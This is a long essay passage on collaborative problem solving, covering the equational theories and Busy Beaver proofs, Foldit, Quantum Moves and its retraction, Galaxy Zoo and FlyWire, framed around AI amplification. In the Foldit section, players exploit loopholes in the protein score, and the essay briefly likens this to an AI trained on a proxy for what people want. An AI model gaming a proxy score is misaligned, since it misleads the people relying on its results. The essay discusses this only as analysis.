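Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. Many difficult refutations, including some of these, used a greedy construction, which builds an infinite table one entry at a time. To show that law A does not imply law B, a contributor would

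1. choose a few entries that already break B;
2. write down rules for adding entries, such that the finished table has to obey A;
3. look for a case in which the rules demand two different values for the same entry, and add a rule that prevents it;
4. repeat the third step until no such case remains.

Automated provers could often find rules that A itself forces. Some cases also needed "inspired" rules that nothing forced, and the contributors never fully automated guessing them. The provers were very useful for testing a guess, since a proof that A and the new rule together imply B shows at once that the rule is bad. People checking greedy constructions by hand often overlooked awkward cases, and Lean exposed gaps that sometimes required major changes to the rules.

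Contributors found other new constructions. One, "magma cohomology", uses an idea from group theory. It attaches an extra component to each element of a known magma, chosen so that obeying a law is equivalent to solving a set of linear equations. A computer can then look for a solution that satisfies A's equations but not B's.

The hardest case was showing that law 1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply law 817. The proof took several months and combined many of the earlier constructions. Several people wrote the Lean version, which is just over 4,000 lines long, from an informal plan that they refined as they went. So a group did share this work, but only after methods that settle thousands of implications at once had failed. Language models were little help with the hard cases, though ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law.

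The project settled its last implication on 14 April 2025. By then it had also taken on the same questions for finite magmas alone, where another 820 implications are true. Greedy constructions cannot refute implications for finite magmas, because they produce infinite tables. Apart from its mirror image, the only finite question the contributors could not settle was whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. An automated prover appeared to show that it does, but only because someone had entered the formula in a way that changed its meaning. In December 2026 David Roberts reported in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026), on his blog theHigherGeometer, that some finite magmas obey law 677 but not law 255, as the project had conjectured.

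### Ten kilobytes of advice

Having 22 million correct answers is not the same as knowing how to answer such questions. In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis launched a competition to find out how much of the project's knowledge fits on a cheat sheet. Tao announced it on his blog, What's new, in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). ("Distillation" here means writing short guidance, not training a model.) Contestants wrote up to 10 kilobytes of advice to help cheap language models judge whether one law implies another. Without help the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Early cheat sheets raised this to 55 to 60 per cent.

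Tao's sample problem asks whether x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w implies x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. It does not. One counterexample uses the numbers 0 to 4, with 1 ◇ 2 = 3, 3 ◇ 1 = 4 and every other result equal to 0. Both sides of the first law are then always 0. But 1 ◇ (2 ◇ 1) is 0, while (1 ◇ 2) ◇ 1 is 4, so the second law fails. A reader can check this table in a minute or two, but can't tell from the two laws to look for it. A good cheat sheet has to give advice on where to look.

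The answers follow strong patterns. During the original project, contributors trained a small neural network to predict from the text of two laws whether one implies the other. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time, and still 98.9 per cent when trained on only one in 200 of the answers. But its predictions come without reasons, and even at its best it gets about 66,000 implications wrong. A table of all the answers can be compressed to 40 kilobytes, four times the size of a cheat sheet, so contestants had to find principles rather than copy the results. For the second stage, Tao and Davis planned to ask for a proof or a counterexample as well as an answer.

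### The fifth busy beaver number

The Busy Beaver Challenge worked on a problem Tibor Radó posed in 1962 about Turing machines, which are very simple model computers. A machine has a few internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. Each instruction covers one combination of state and symbol, and specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops if it reaches a combination with no instruction.

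S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of zeros. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because it could also be used to determine whether any given machine ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Some individual values can still be found, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

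There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Most differ only in instructions they never use or in the names of their states, so leaving each instruction blank until a machine reaches it reduces the number to 181,385,789. A computer can find the ones that stop by running them for 47 million steps, so the hard part is proving that the others never stop.

Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 as a website with a chat server. Hundreds of people joined, most of them programmers or students with no academic post. They divided the work by writing deciders, programs that try to determine whether a machine stops. Most deciders search for a description that fits the machine's starting situation, still fits after one step from any situation it fits, and never fits a stopped machine. Suppose that whenever a machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and stays in state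 A. The description "in state A, with only zeros under the head and to its right" then meets all three conditions, so the machine never stops.

The number of unsolved machines served as a public score, as the bound on H1 had for the prime-gaps project. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports how many machines each method settled in the final proof. A check for simple loops settled 175.4 million. A second decider settled another 6.0 million, using an idea from a program that Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had published in 2003. The proof handles the remaining 8,252 with settings or certificates chosen for particular machines, except for 13 that have their own proofs.

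### Thirteen machines

Contributors called the last 13 "sporadic machines". Blanchard and colleagues record who worked on each.

| Machines | Behaviour | Analysis | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "finned" machines | Vary three numbers while keeping them in a fixed relation | Justin Blanchard | Maja Kądziołka |
| Five "shift overflow counters" | Run two binary counters and would stop if one overflowed at the wrong time | Shawn Ligocki | Jason Yuen and Kądziołka |
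| Skelet #1 | Settles into a loop after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps | Pavel Kropitz and Ligocki | Kądziołka |
| Skelet #10 | Runs two counters based on the Fibonacci numbers | Daniel Briggs and Ligocki, independently | Kądziołka |
| Skelet #17 | Transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way | savask and Chris Xu | mxdys |

Most of the hard remaining machines were solved by one or two people who studied how a whole machine behaved. The group divided this work further, into stages. For Skelet #17, the last machine to be solved, the pseudonymous contributor savask worked out what the machine does to its list of numbers, Xu proved in a separate paper that it never stops, and another pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, wrote a different proof in Coq. Someone who didn't know what the question was about could not have done any of these stages in fifteen minutes.

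Georgiev had identified all 13 machines by 2003. His program left 43 machines unsolved, including eight of the 13, and he had marked the five finned machines as easy to prove by hand. If the program was right, one person had come within 43 machines of the answer almost twenty years before the challenge began. But it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal that others could hardly check, so much of what the group added was a reason to believe the result.

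In the next case, S(6), some pieces of the divided problem are far harder than others. It involves about 33 billion machines, and by 2025 contributors had reduced the unsolved ones to about 1,214. Whether one of these, named Antihydra, ever stops depends on a question in arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each step adds half of the current number, rounded down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops only if at some point the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but Blanchard and colleagues expect a proof to be extremely hard because the question resembles the unsolved Collatz conjecture. Finding S(6) requires answering this question even if every other machine is solved, and they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

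### A proof from mxdys

Formal proof was not part of the original plan for the Busy Beaver Challenge. At first, contributors trusted a decider only if someone had written out a proof that it worked and a second person had programmed it independently and got the same results. Allen Brady had used a less strict standard to settle S(4) in 1983, going through long printouts of the remaining machines until it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would stop.

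In the spring of 2024 mxdys released a Coq proof that went through all the five-state machines. The first version left 82 machines unsolved, the next left only Skelet #17, and the third was complete, proving that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof included almost all of the group's work from the previous two years, along with new and improved deciders by mxdys. It also generated and checked all 181 million machines inside Coq, which most of the group had thought impractical. Many people had contributed deciders, but one person turned them into a complete proof by going against the consensus.

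The new proof made the old system of double-checking unnecessary. Because Coq had checked everything, mxdys could reuse Kądziołka and Yuen's proofs for 12 of the sporadic machines, and nobody needed to know who mxdys was. The main theorem and its definitions fit in a 121-line file, which a reader can follow without knowing Coq. Anyone who reads that file and trusts Coq has good reason to believe the result. Several Coq experts also reviewed the proof, partly to make sure it didn't exploit a bug in Coq.

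It is harder to say whether anyone understands the whole of either result. The busy beaver proof has a simple plan, which is to list the machines, run the deciders and deal with the 13 exceptions. The full proof, including the parts by Kądziołka and Yuen, has nearly 38,000 lines, but nobody needs to know them all to believe it. The results of the Equational Theories Project form even less of a whole. Nobody could check its roughly 600,000 formal results by hand, so by the strict definition the group went beyond its members in grasp. But a telephone directory is also too long for anyone to hold in their head. Most of the project's answers don't build on one another to reach a deeper conclusion, so the achievement is closer to going beyond in amount.

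In these projects, every piece had an exact statement, and the kernel checked its proof regardless of how persuasive the argument sounded. A tree of people answering questions about transit systems has no comparable test. Without the kernel, somebody would have had to judge the hardest pieces, which for Skelet #17 would have meant following an argument that takes up almost 7,000 lines in Coq.

A proof assistant can also help a small team that knows its problem well. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ*, worked together in person on equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, and formalised their proof in the proof assistant Isabelle while developing it. They showed that no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions, even among equations with at most 11 unknowns and a degree of at most about 1.7 × 10^63. The argument defines more than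 30 intermediate polynomials, and formalising it exposed gaps and mistakes in existing proofs. The first version of the paper still gave the wrong numbers. The team had formalised the main argument but not the degree calculation, which they had copied by hand into another program.

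## Foldit and Quantum Moves: scientific problems as games

A proof assistant can't settle most scientific problems, but a computer can at least score attempted answers to some of them, which is enough to make a game. Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, scores the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, normally the one with the lowest energy. Players pull a chain about on the screen while a formula from Rosetta, a protein-modelling program, estimates its energy, and lower energy earns a higher score.

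The idea for Foldit came from volunteers who had lent their home computers to run Rosetta. In *Protein designer David Baker*, a 2020 interview, Baker recalls that the volunteers could watch the program folding proteins on a screen saver, and some wrote in to say they could do better themselves.

Players have tools for detailed adjustments. "Shake" rearranges the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the chain's backbone, so they pack together better. "Wiggle" adjusts the whole chain until no small movement lowers the energy. Rubber bands pull chosen parts together. Players can save a series of moves as an automated "recipe" and share it, and team members can pass half-finished structures to one another.

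Foldit isn't factored cognition, since every player sees the whole protein. But most players know little biochemistry and don't need to know more, because the scoring formula covers how molecules interact, as Koepnick and Haydon point out. Players also don't need to know what a protein does or why anyone wants its structure. In that respect each puzzle is a self-contained sub-task, and the scientists handle the larger problem.

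### Three players and a monkey virus

The Mason–Pfizer monkey virus causes a form of AIDS in monkeys. For more than a decade, researchers had crystals of one of its enzymes, a protease, but could not work out the enzyme's structure. X-rays passing through a crystal produce a pattern of spots that lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. A model close enough to the molecule's true shape can supply the missing information, but none of the available models was close enough. Even a new automated method that worked in over half of comparable cases failed.

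Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011), in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game*, describe giving the problem to Foldit players as a three-week contest. The players started from ten rough models made with a different technique, nuclear magnetic resonance. In one team, three people made the decisive improvements:

1. spvincent used a tool for combining parts of different models, and quickly got one region much closer to the true shape.
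2. grabhorn took over spvincent's model and improved the packing of the side chains in its core.
3. mimi took over grabhorn's model and tucked in a loop at one end.

The scientists then ran the top-scoring models through a program that tests how well each one fits the X-ray data. mimi's fitted well enough to stand out. Within hours they were almost certain it was right, and they finished the structure a few days later.

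The players supplied the shape, and the scientists supplied the starting models, the tool for combining them and the final test. That test didn't depend on the game's score, so nobody had to trust the players or Rosetta's formula. The relay is a good example of people building on each other's work. But each of the three players could see all 114 amino acids, and we don't know whether one of them could have made all three improvements with more time.

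The choice of starting models also mattered. In a blind prediction contest the year before, Foldit players had often begun with models that Rosetta had already optimised. Almost any change lowered their score, so they made tiny adjustments and ended up with a wrong shape close to the one they started from. On proteins with known relatives, they did worse than the best automated methods. But in one case, Rosetta had produced five models of a protein and ranked a very accurate one fourth. A Foldit team picked it out, moved one section and submitted the best model from any group. For the protease, the scientists chose starting models with poor scores so that players had room to improve them.

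### Blue Fuse

Recipes gave players a way to collaborate without working on the same protein. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) focuses on how the recipes evolved. Over three and a half months, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times. Anyone could copy a public recipe and alter it, and the game recorded which recipe came from which.

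The most popular recipes dealt with a common way of getting stuck. Atoms repel each other strongly when they overlap, so in a crowded structure a move towards a better shape often causes a clash first. In August 2009 a player called Grom wrote Quake, which repeatedly squeezes the protein with rubber bands and releases it. Two months later an update let recipes change the strength of the repulsion. Steven Pletsch used this in Acid Tweeker, which another player, vertex, adapted into Blue Fuse. Blue Fuse repeatedly turns the repulsion down so that the atoms can settle closer together, then turns it up again to push them apart. Players ran it more than 24,000 times.

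Baker's laboratory had meanwhile developed a then-unpublished algorithm called Fast Relax. Its older method, Classic Relax, gradually increased the repulsion over a run. Fast Relax repeats this increase in cycles, dropping the repulsion sharply at the start of each one, which is essentially what Blue Fuse does.

Khatib and colleagues compared the three algorithms on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse beat Classic Relax, and Fast Relax beat them both. But Fast Relax had access to more powerful versions of the basic tools. When the scientists rewrote Fast Relax using only the tools players had, Blue Fuse did better in runs of up to 200 seconds. Players typically ran Blue Fuse for about 122 seconds.

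The scientists had provided shake, wiggle and the control for repulsion, and the players found out how to combine them. This was a real discovery, but not one beyond what experts could conceive, since experts made it at about the same time. It was also less of a collective discovery than one might expect from the several hundred people who wrote recipes. Blue Fuse descends directly from the work of two of them, and the others mostly tried it out and recommended it.

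Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced a top model without a player deciding when to use it and on which part of the protein. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019) reports that the winning players generally agreed it was best to fold by hand early and run recipes towards the end.

### Loopholes in the score

In protein design, players choose the amino acids as well as the shape. For *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and seven days to turn it into a new protein. The scientists then made some of the designs in the laboratory to see whether they folded.

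A protein design works only if the intended shape has lower energy than every other shape the chain could take. Foldit can't check them all, so it scored only the intended shape. The early winners were long, stretched-out helices with no interior, which scored very well but would not have settled into a single stable shape. The scientists added rules, including one that required a certain share of the protein to be buried in its interior. Players then found that bundles of three or four helices scored best and stopped designing anything else, so the scientists limited helices to half of the chain.

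The next designs looked like the work of experts, but most of them failed. Their backbones had bends that are rare in natural proteins, and Rosetta's formula underestimated how much these bends raise a protein's energy. Professional users hadn't noticed the mistake because they usually built their models from pieces of natural proteins. The scientists corrected the formula and gave the players better tools for building the backbone.

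| Designs | Tested | Folded properly |
|---|---|---|
| Helix bundles | 12 | 6 |
| Mixed structures, before the correction | 37 | 4 |
| Mixed structures, after the correction | 97 | 46 |

The 56 successes covered 20 different folds, one of which nobody had seen in nature. The scientists worked out detailed structures for four of the proteins, and all four closely matched the players' models.

The players came up with all the shapes and sequences, and some were clearly inventive. But the success rate for mixed structures rose from 11 to 47 per cent because the scientists improved the score and the tools. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (2021) reports that the players made more than ten million models, and the scientists used computer predictions to reject designs that seemed likely to fold into a different shape. Thirty-six players produced the 56 successful designs. At least two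 people worked together on 19 of the designs, and one person working alone made each of the other 37, so the study is better evidence that amateurs can be creative than that groups can go beyond their members.

Training an AI system on a stand-in for what people want carries the same risk. The players found high-scoring but useless answers without trying to deceive anyone.

### After AlphaFold

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. On the Foldit forum, a player called maithra asked whether everyone should stop folding proteins. A reply suggested that the question now was what deep learning could do for protein design. Later, bkoep announced in *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit* that the game's developers had made AlphaFold available inside it for certain puzzles.

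Since AlphaFold, crystallographers who need a rough starting model can usually get one from a computer, so a three-week contest like the one for the protease would rarely be worthwhile today. CoSeC's *AlphaFold Revolution for Crystallographic Software* (2022), by the leader of a team that develops such software, calls the effect on existing programs "significant, if not devastating".

Foldit is now used for other problems. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), players improve structures that researchers have already determined from crystals. *Drugit* (2025) describes a version of the game for designing small molecules that might become drugs. Over ten rounds, players proposed several thousand molecules meant to bind to a particular human protein. Experts chose some to make and test, and one bound to the protein in the way its designer had intended.

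### Carrying an atom without spilling it

Physicists at Aarhus University built Quantum Moves to find out whether players could also help with quantum physics. In a level called BringHomeWater, an atom sits in a fixed trap, and the player must fetch it with an optical tweezer, a focused laser beam that can hold and move atoms. The atom appears as a liquid that sloshes when the tweezer moves, and the player has to bring it back quickly without spilling it.

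Fidelity measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target, with 1 a perfect match. Reaching 0.999 is easy with plenty of time and impossible with too little, so the aim is to find the shortest time that allows it. In *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (2015), Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues analysed about 12,000 attempts by 300 players. The team's best algorithm, KASS, could not get below 0.29 in the game's units of time, even after 740 million trials. The players' fastest solutions weren't precise enough on their own, but when the team used them as starting points for an algorithm, the time fell to 0.20. A new algorithm modelled on the players' strategies reduced it to 0.19.

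*Nature* published the paper in 2016, with the claim that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". The following year Dries Sels, a physicist in Boston, tried one of the simplest algorithms there is. Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Divide the available time into, say, 40 steps and give the tweezer a random position at each.
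2. Pick a step, try all 128 allowed positions there, and keep the one that gives the highest fidelity.
3. Do the same for the other steps in random order, and repeat the whole sweep until nothing changes.

One sweep takes a few seconds on a laptop, and many starts needed only about four sweeps. Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, programmed the method independently and reached a fidelity of 0.999 in a time of 0.16. The tweezer in this test was slightly stronger than the one in the original study, but that should change the time by only about 3 per cent. Two standard algorithms with random starts also beat the players easily. One of them was the Krotov method, on which KASS was based.

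Sels also explained why the players had done so well. A tweezer of strength A and width σ can hold an atom of mass m only if its acceleration stays below A/(mσ√e), where e is about 2.718. Moving smoothly over a distance L in time T, starting and finishing at rest, takes a peak acceleration of 6L/T². Putting these together gives a minimum time of

T = √(6mLσ√e / A),

which for the numbers in the game is between 0.092 and 0.102. Fidelity does rise steeply at around that time, though reaching 0.999 takes longer. Planck's constant, which appears in nearly every quantum calculation, is missing from the formula because the problem is almost entirely one of classical physics. Anyone who has carried a full cup across a room already has a good idea of how to solve it.

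### One wrong sign

It was still unclear why KASS performed so badly. The Aarhus team at first disputed the criticism, and Grønlund waited almost half a year for the original code. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) traces the problem to a single wrong sign in a formula. At each step, the algorithm should have adjusted the tweezer's strength to improve the result, but it did the opposite. When there was plenty of time, it reached the target before this did much harm. When time was short, it kept turning the tweezer down until the tweezer could no longer carry the atom, and most of the 740 million trials went into switching the tweezer off in this way.

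With the sign corrected, KASS beat every player's solution. Grønlund also found that the team had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one it used on random starts, so the comparison would have been unfair even without the error. Players had found only one of the two strategies the paper credited to them, and the algorithm had found the other.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the team's request, according to Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. The Aarhus team acknowledges in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that it had compared the players with a "severely handicapped algorithm" and that small tests at the time would have exposed the error. After the correction, the algorithm alone did about as well as players and algorithm together had done in the original paper.

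The players' solutions were just as good in 2020 as in 2016, but the rival they had been compared with was broken. A claim that a crowd beat its rivals is only as strong as the rivals tested. The same applies to amplification. If a tree of AI helpers beats a single model that was badly set up, the result is little evidence for the tree.

The Foldit results mostly hold up better by this standard. Specialists had worked on the protease for over a decade, and Baker's laboratory tested Blue Fuse against its own best algorithm. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) describes a contest between Foldit players, trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs. A team of Foldit players built the most accurate structure when the disordered parts were left out. The design study is weaker because it compared the players' success rate with those in earlier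 reports and didn't give experts the same puzzles. None of these studies compared a team with its own best member working alone for as long.

### Quantum Moves 2

The Aarhus team rewrote its code and released a new game with three problems, one of them a version of BringHomeWater. In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) used the game to test whether an algorithm does better with players' starting points than with random ones.

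In the new BringHomeWater, a standard algorithm called GRAPE found only the slower of two strategies from some 20,000 random starts, but it found both from the players' starts. The faster strategy begins by moving the tweezer behind the atom, away from the target, which gives the atom a sort of run-up. In the random starts, the tweezer jumped to a new position at every instant and almost never stayed behind the atom long enough for this to work, whereas a person dragging a cursor moves it smoothly. When the team made the random starts hold each position for longer, at most about 3.5 per cent of them led to the faster strategy, compared with 13 per cent of the players' starts.

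But Sels's simple algorithm also found the faster strategy from random starts, and did so very efficiently once the tweezer was fixed at full strength. Jensen and colleagues expect that GRAPE would probably find it too, from random starts made of a few straight lines. If so, the players largely contributed the smoothness of hand movements, which a programmer could quickly add.

Sels's algorithm did badly on the other two problems, which involve clouds of interacting atoms. The players' starts were more reliable across all three. On the hardest problem, players' starts gave the best results at some durations and random starts did at others. When the team allowed only a small number of starts, GRAPE did better with the players' starts on every problem. Jensen and colleagues call this a baseline study and don't claim that players would still have an advantage over algorithms designed with more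 expert knowledge.

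## Galaxy Zoo and FlyWire: classifying and tracing by volunteers

A Foldit puzzle could occupy a player for days, but other citizen-science projects need only a few seconds of attention at a time because they give many people the same small question and combine the answers. This is the simplest way to divide labour, since no contributor has to wait for or know about anyone else's answer.

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

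10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942,

so the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. Larger groups can make up for much weaker voters. If 39 people are each right only 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 10 per cent of the time, which is much worse than asking one person.

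The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently. Suppose one question in ten misleads everybody, and people are right 89 per cent of the time on the rest. Each person's overall score is still 80 per cent, but a majority of five is right only 89 per cent of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 90 per cent.

### Which way do the spirals turn?

Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007. It showed volunteers pictures of galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and gave them six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and "star or don't know". By late November, 85,276 people had cast more than 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies, or about 39 people per galaxy. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted a galaxy as cleanly classified if at least ten people had voted on it and more than 80 per cent of them agreed.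 About a third of the galaxies passed, and the results closely matched those of professional astronomers.

Astronomers expect equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise spirals, since the direction depends only on which side we see a galaxy from. The volunteers' clean results contained 17,100 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise ones. If the two were equally common, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the excess came either from a real asymmetry in the universe or from a bias in how the volunteers classified galaxies.

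To find out which, the team put mirror images of some of the galaxies on the website. Mirroring would have turned a real excess of anticlockwise spirals into an excess of clockwise ones, but the volunteers still saw more anticlockwise spirals. In one comparison, they cleanly classified 839 galaxies as clockwise and 923 as anticlockwise in unmirrored pictures, and 864 and 905 in mirrored ones. When Land and colleagues kept only the galaxies that were cleanly classified in both versions, they had 739 of each.

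The bias distorted the totals by making anticlockwise spirals slightly more likely to reach 80 per cent agreement. It probably didn't make any clean classification wrong, because about 35 strangers would have had to press the same wrong button. Land and colleagues could not tell whether people find anticlockwise patterns easier to see or whether something about the website encouraged them to press the anticlockwise button. They had also tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but this made little difference, and such weighting can't correct a bias that the majority shares.

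Some researchers still argue for a real asymmetry. *Detection of a Dipole in the Handedness of Spiral Galaxies* (2011) objects that Galaxy Zoo assumed the same bias for bright galaxies as for faint ones, whose direction is harder to judge. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) replaced the volunteers with a computer program. The signal was significantly stronger in mirrored images than in the originals, so the mirror test is evidently still needed when software does the classifying.

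Copies of one AI model are likely to share far more of their biases than 85,000 volunteers do, so a vote among the copies could look very reliable and still be wrong. Galaxy Zoo's astronomers exposed the bias in their volunteers' votes by flipping the pictures rather than adding voters. This worked because they knew how the flip should change a correct answer.

### The blob beside the galaxy

Galaxy Zoo also had a discussion forum, and two of its best-known discoveries began there within weeks of the launch. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying a spiral galaxy when she noticed a green blob beside it, according to the *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space* (2011). Other volunteers had already seen the blob, but *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a review of the project, notes that van Arkel was the first to ask about it.

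Astronomers then studied the object, now known as Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"), with several telescopes and a satellite. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) found hot, glowing gas but nothing nearby obviously bright enough to make it glow. They argued that a quasar, an extremely bright galactic centre powered by a black hole, had faded in the neighbouring galaxy within the past 100,000 years, and that its earlier light was still reaching the gas. Van Arkel co-authored that paper and a follow-up using the Hubble Space Telescope, *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel, Lintott and colleagues, 2012).

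The second discovery took longer. Galaxy Zoo's *Peas in the Universe, Goodwill and a History of Zooite Collaboration* (2009) records that on 11 August 2007 a volunteer called Pat asked whether a bright green galaxy was a quasar. The next day van Arkel found a similar one and called it "Give peas a chance!" Others joined in the joke by posting small green objects of their own. Over 11 months, 105 volunteers contributed to the thread, though 13 of them wrote 79 per cent of the posts. The volunteers learned to read the objects' spectra, which show how much light arrives at each wavelength, and agreed on criteria for a true pea. Some wrote database queries to find more.

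The volunteers could not explain what the peas were, and in July 2008 Carolin Cardamone, a graduate student on the science team, took over the analysis. Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues used about a hundred of the volunteers' examples to define the peas by colour and found 251 in the survey (*Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, 2009). Most of the peas whose spectra they could classify were small galaxies forming stars extremely fast. The survey's software had labelled 215 of the 251 as stars because they looked like points of light.

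If volunteers could only have answered set questions, both observations would have been lost. They could classify the spiral galaxy correctly without mentioning the blob. Someone who saw a pea could press "star or don't know", and if enough others did the same, the vote would have made a mistake look certain.

A seventh button for "something odd" might have caught the Voorwerp, but somebody would still have had to look through everything people flagged and decide what was worth telescope time. To discover the peas, volunteers also needed a place to compare examples, since a single small green dot is not very interesting. In a tree, a side remark about an odd object would easily get lost on the way up.

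An astronomer working alone could have had every idea that these two discoveries required. The Voorwerp stood out strongly in only one of the survey's five colour filters, and five inequalities were enough to pick out the peas, so a computer could have found both if anyone had known to search for them. An astronomer could also have looked through all 893,212 galaxies in about 31 forty-hour weeks, at a guess of five seconds each. The volunteers did far more looking than any astronomer had time for, and the forum let them pursue questions that nobody had assigned.

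### Three million corrections

FlyWire applied a similar division of labour to a much harder job, mapping a fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes a map of 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. The researchers started from another group's electron-microscope images of thin slices of one female fly's brain.

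AI did most of the tracing. A neural network marked the boundaries between cells, and software joined the areas within those boundaries into three-dimensional segments. A separate program found the synapses. People had to correct two kinds of mistake in the segments. A *split error* leaves one neuron in several pieces, and a *merge error* joins parts of different neurons. To fix a split, a proofreader looks at the images and decides whether two pieces belong to the same cell.

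People made 3,013,513 edits at an estimated average of 79 seconds each, or about 33 years of full-time work. At first, fly researchers did much of this work by correcting the neurons they were studying. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, helped by volunteers, including experienced players of Eyewire, a brain-mapping game. The professionals practised on an average of more than 200 cells each before they could edit the real map. The individual decisions were small, but the people making them had far more training than Galaxy Zoo's volunteers or a helper with fifteen minutes.

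Anyone with editing access could revise a neuron without putting the change to a vote, even after someone had marked the neuron complete, and the system flagged completed neurons that later changed a lot. To measure accuracy, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons, mixed in with others that had been flagged as suspicious, without knowing which were which. The original versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly included parts.

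That figure makes the map look somewhat better than it is. Thin twigs take up little volume but contain most of the places where neurons receive signals, and only 44.7 per cent of these sites were attached to a proofread neuron. Expert reviewers might also share the original proofreaders' misconceptions. Comparing the map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain is a better test for shared mistakes, because a different team made the earlier map from different images with different software. The two maps largely agreed on the strong connections and on the number of cells of each type.

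The original images had been flipped left to right, which affected every neuron in the map. The error came to light when three members of the project noticed that a structure known to be lopsided in fruit flies appeared to be on the wrong side. Ordinary proofreading would not have revealed it, because two pieces of a neuron fit together just as well in a mirror image, so all three million edits could have been correct and the map would still have been reversed. Finding the error took people who knew what a whole fly brain should look like.

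No individual could realistically have produced this map. The corrections alone would have taken a whole career, and nobody can keep 139,255 neurons in mind. By the strict definition, the group grasped more than any member could, but mainly because the map is so large. A trained proofreader could check any particular join, and the map consists of a huge number of these familiar judgements.

The map is useful because it shows how neurons connect. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced a path from the three small eyes on top of the fly's head, through a dozen connecting neurons, to cells that run down towards the body. From the arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory connections, they proposed that the circuit makes the fly roll to turn these eyes towards the light. The map let them see the route, but they formed the hypothesis themselves by studying a circuit small enough for them to understand.

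### Software that learns from proofreaders

By 2026 AI was also doing some of the proofreading. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on decisions people had made while mapping a male fly's nervous system. They ran it on about a million loose fragments that nobody would otherwise have examined, and it attached 200,000 of them to neurons, with an expected error rate below 3 per cent. Attaching these fragments would have taken people about four years of full-time work, but it raised the share of synapses with both ends on identified neurons by only 1.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues don't expect manual proofreading to become unnecessary in the near term.

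The finished map appeared in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives its size as 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord.

General-purpose models are much worse at this work than models trained for it. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) found that language models corrected splits well but struggled with merges. Li, Wang and colleagues tested newer models in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), on a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, neither of which is now its developer's best model, scored between 57 and 73 per cent on fly and mouse brains. Smaller open models that they trained on hundreds of thousands of experts' decisions scored about 95 per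 cent on splits and 91 per cent on merges.

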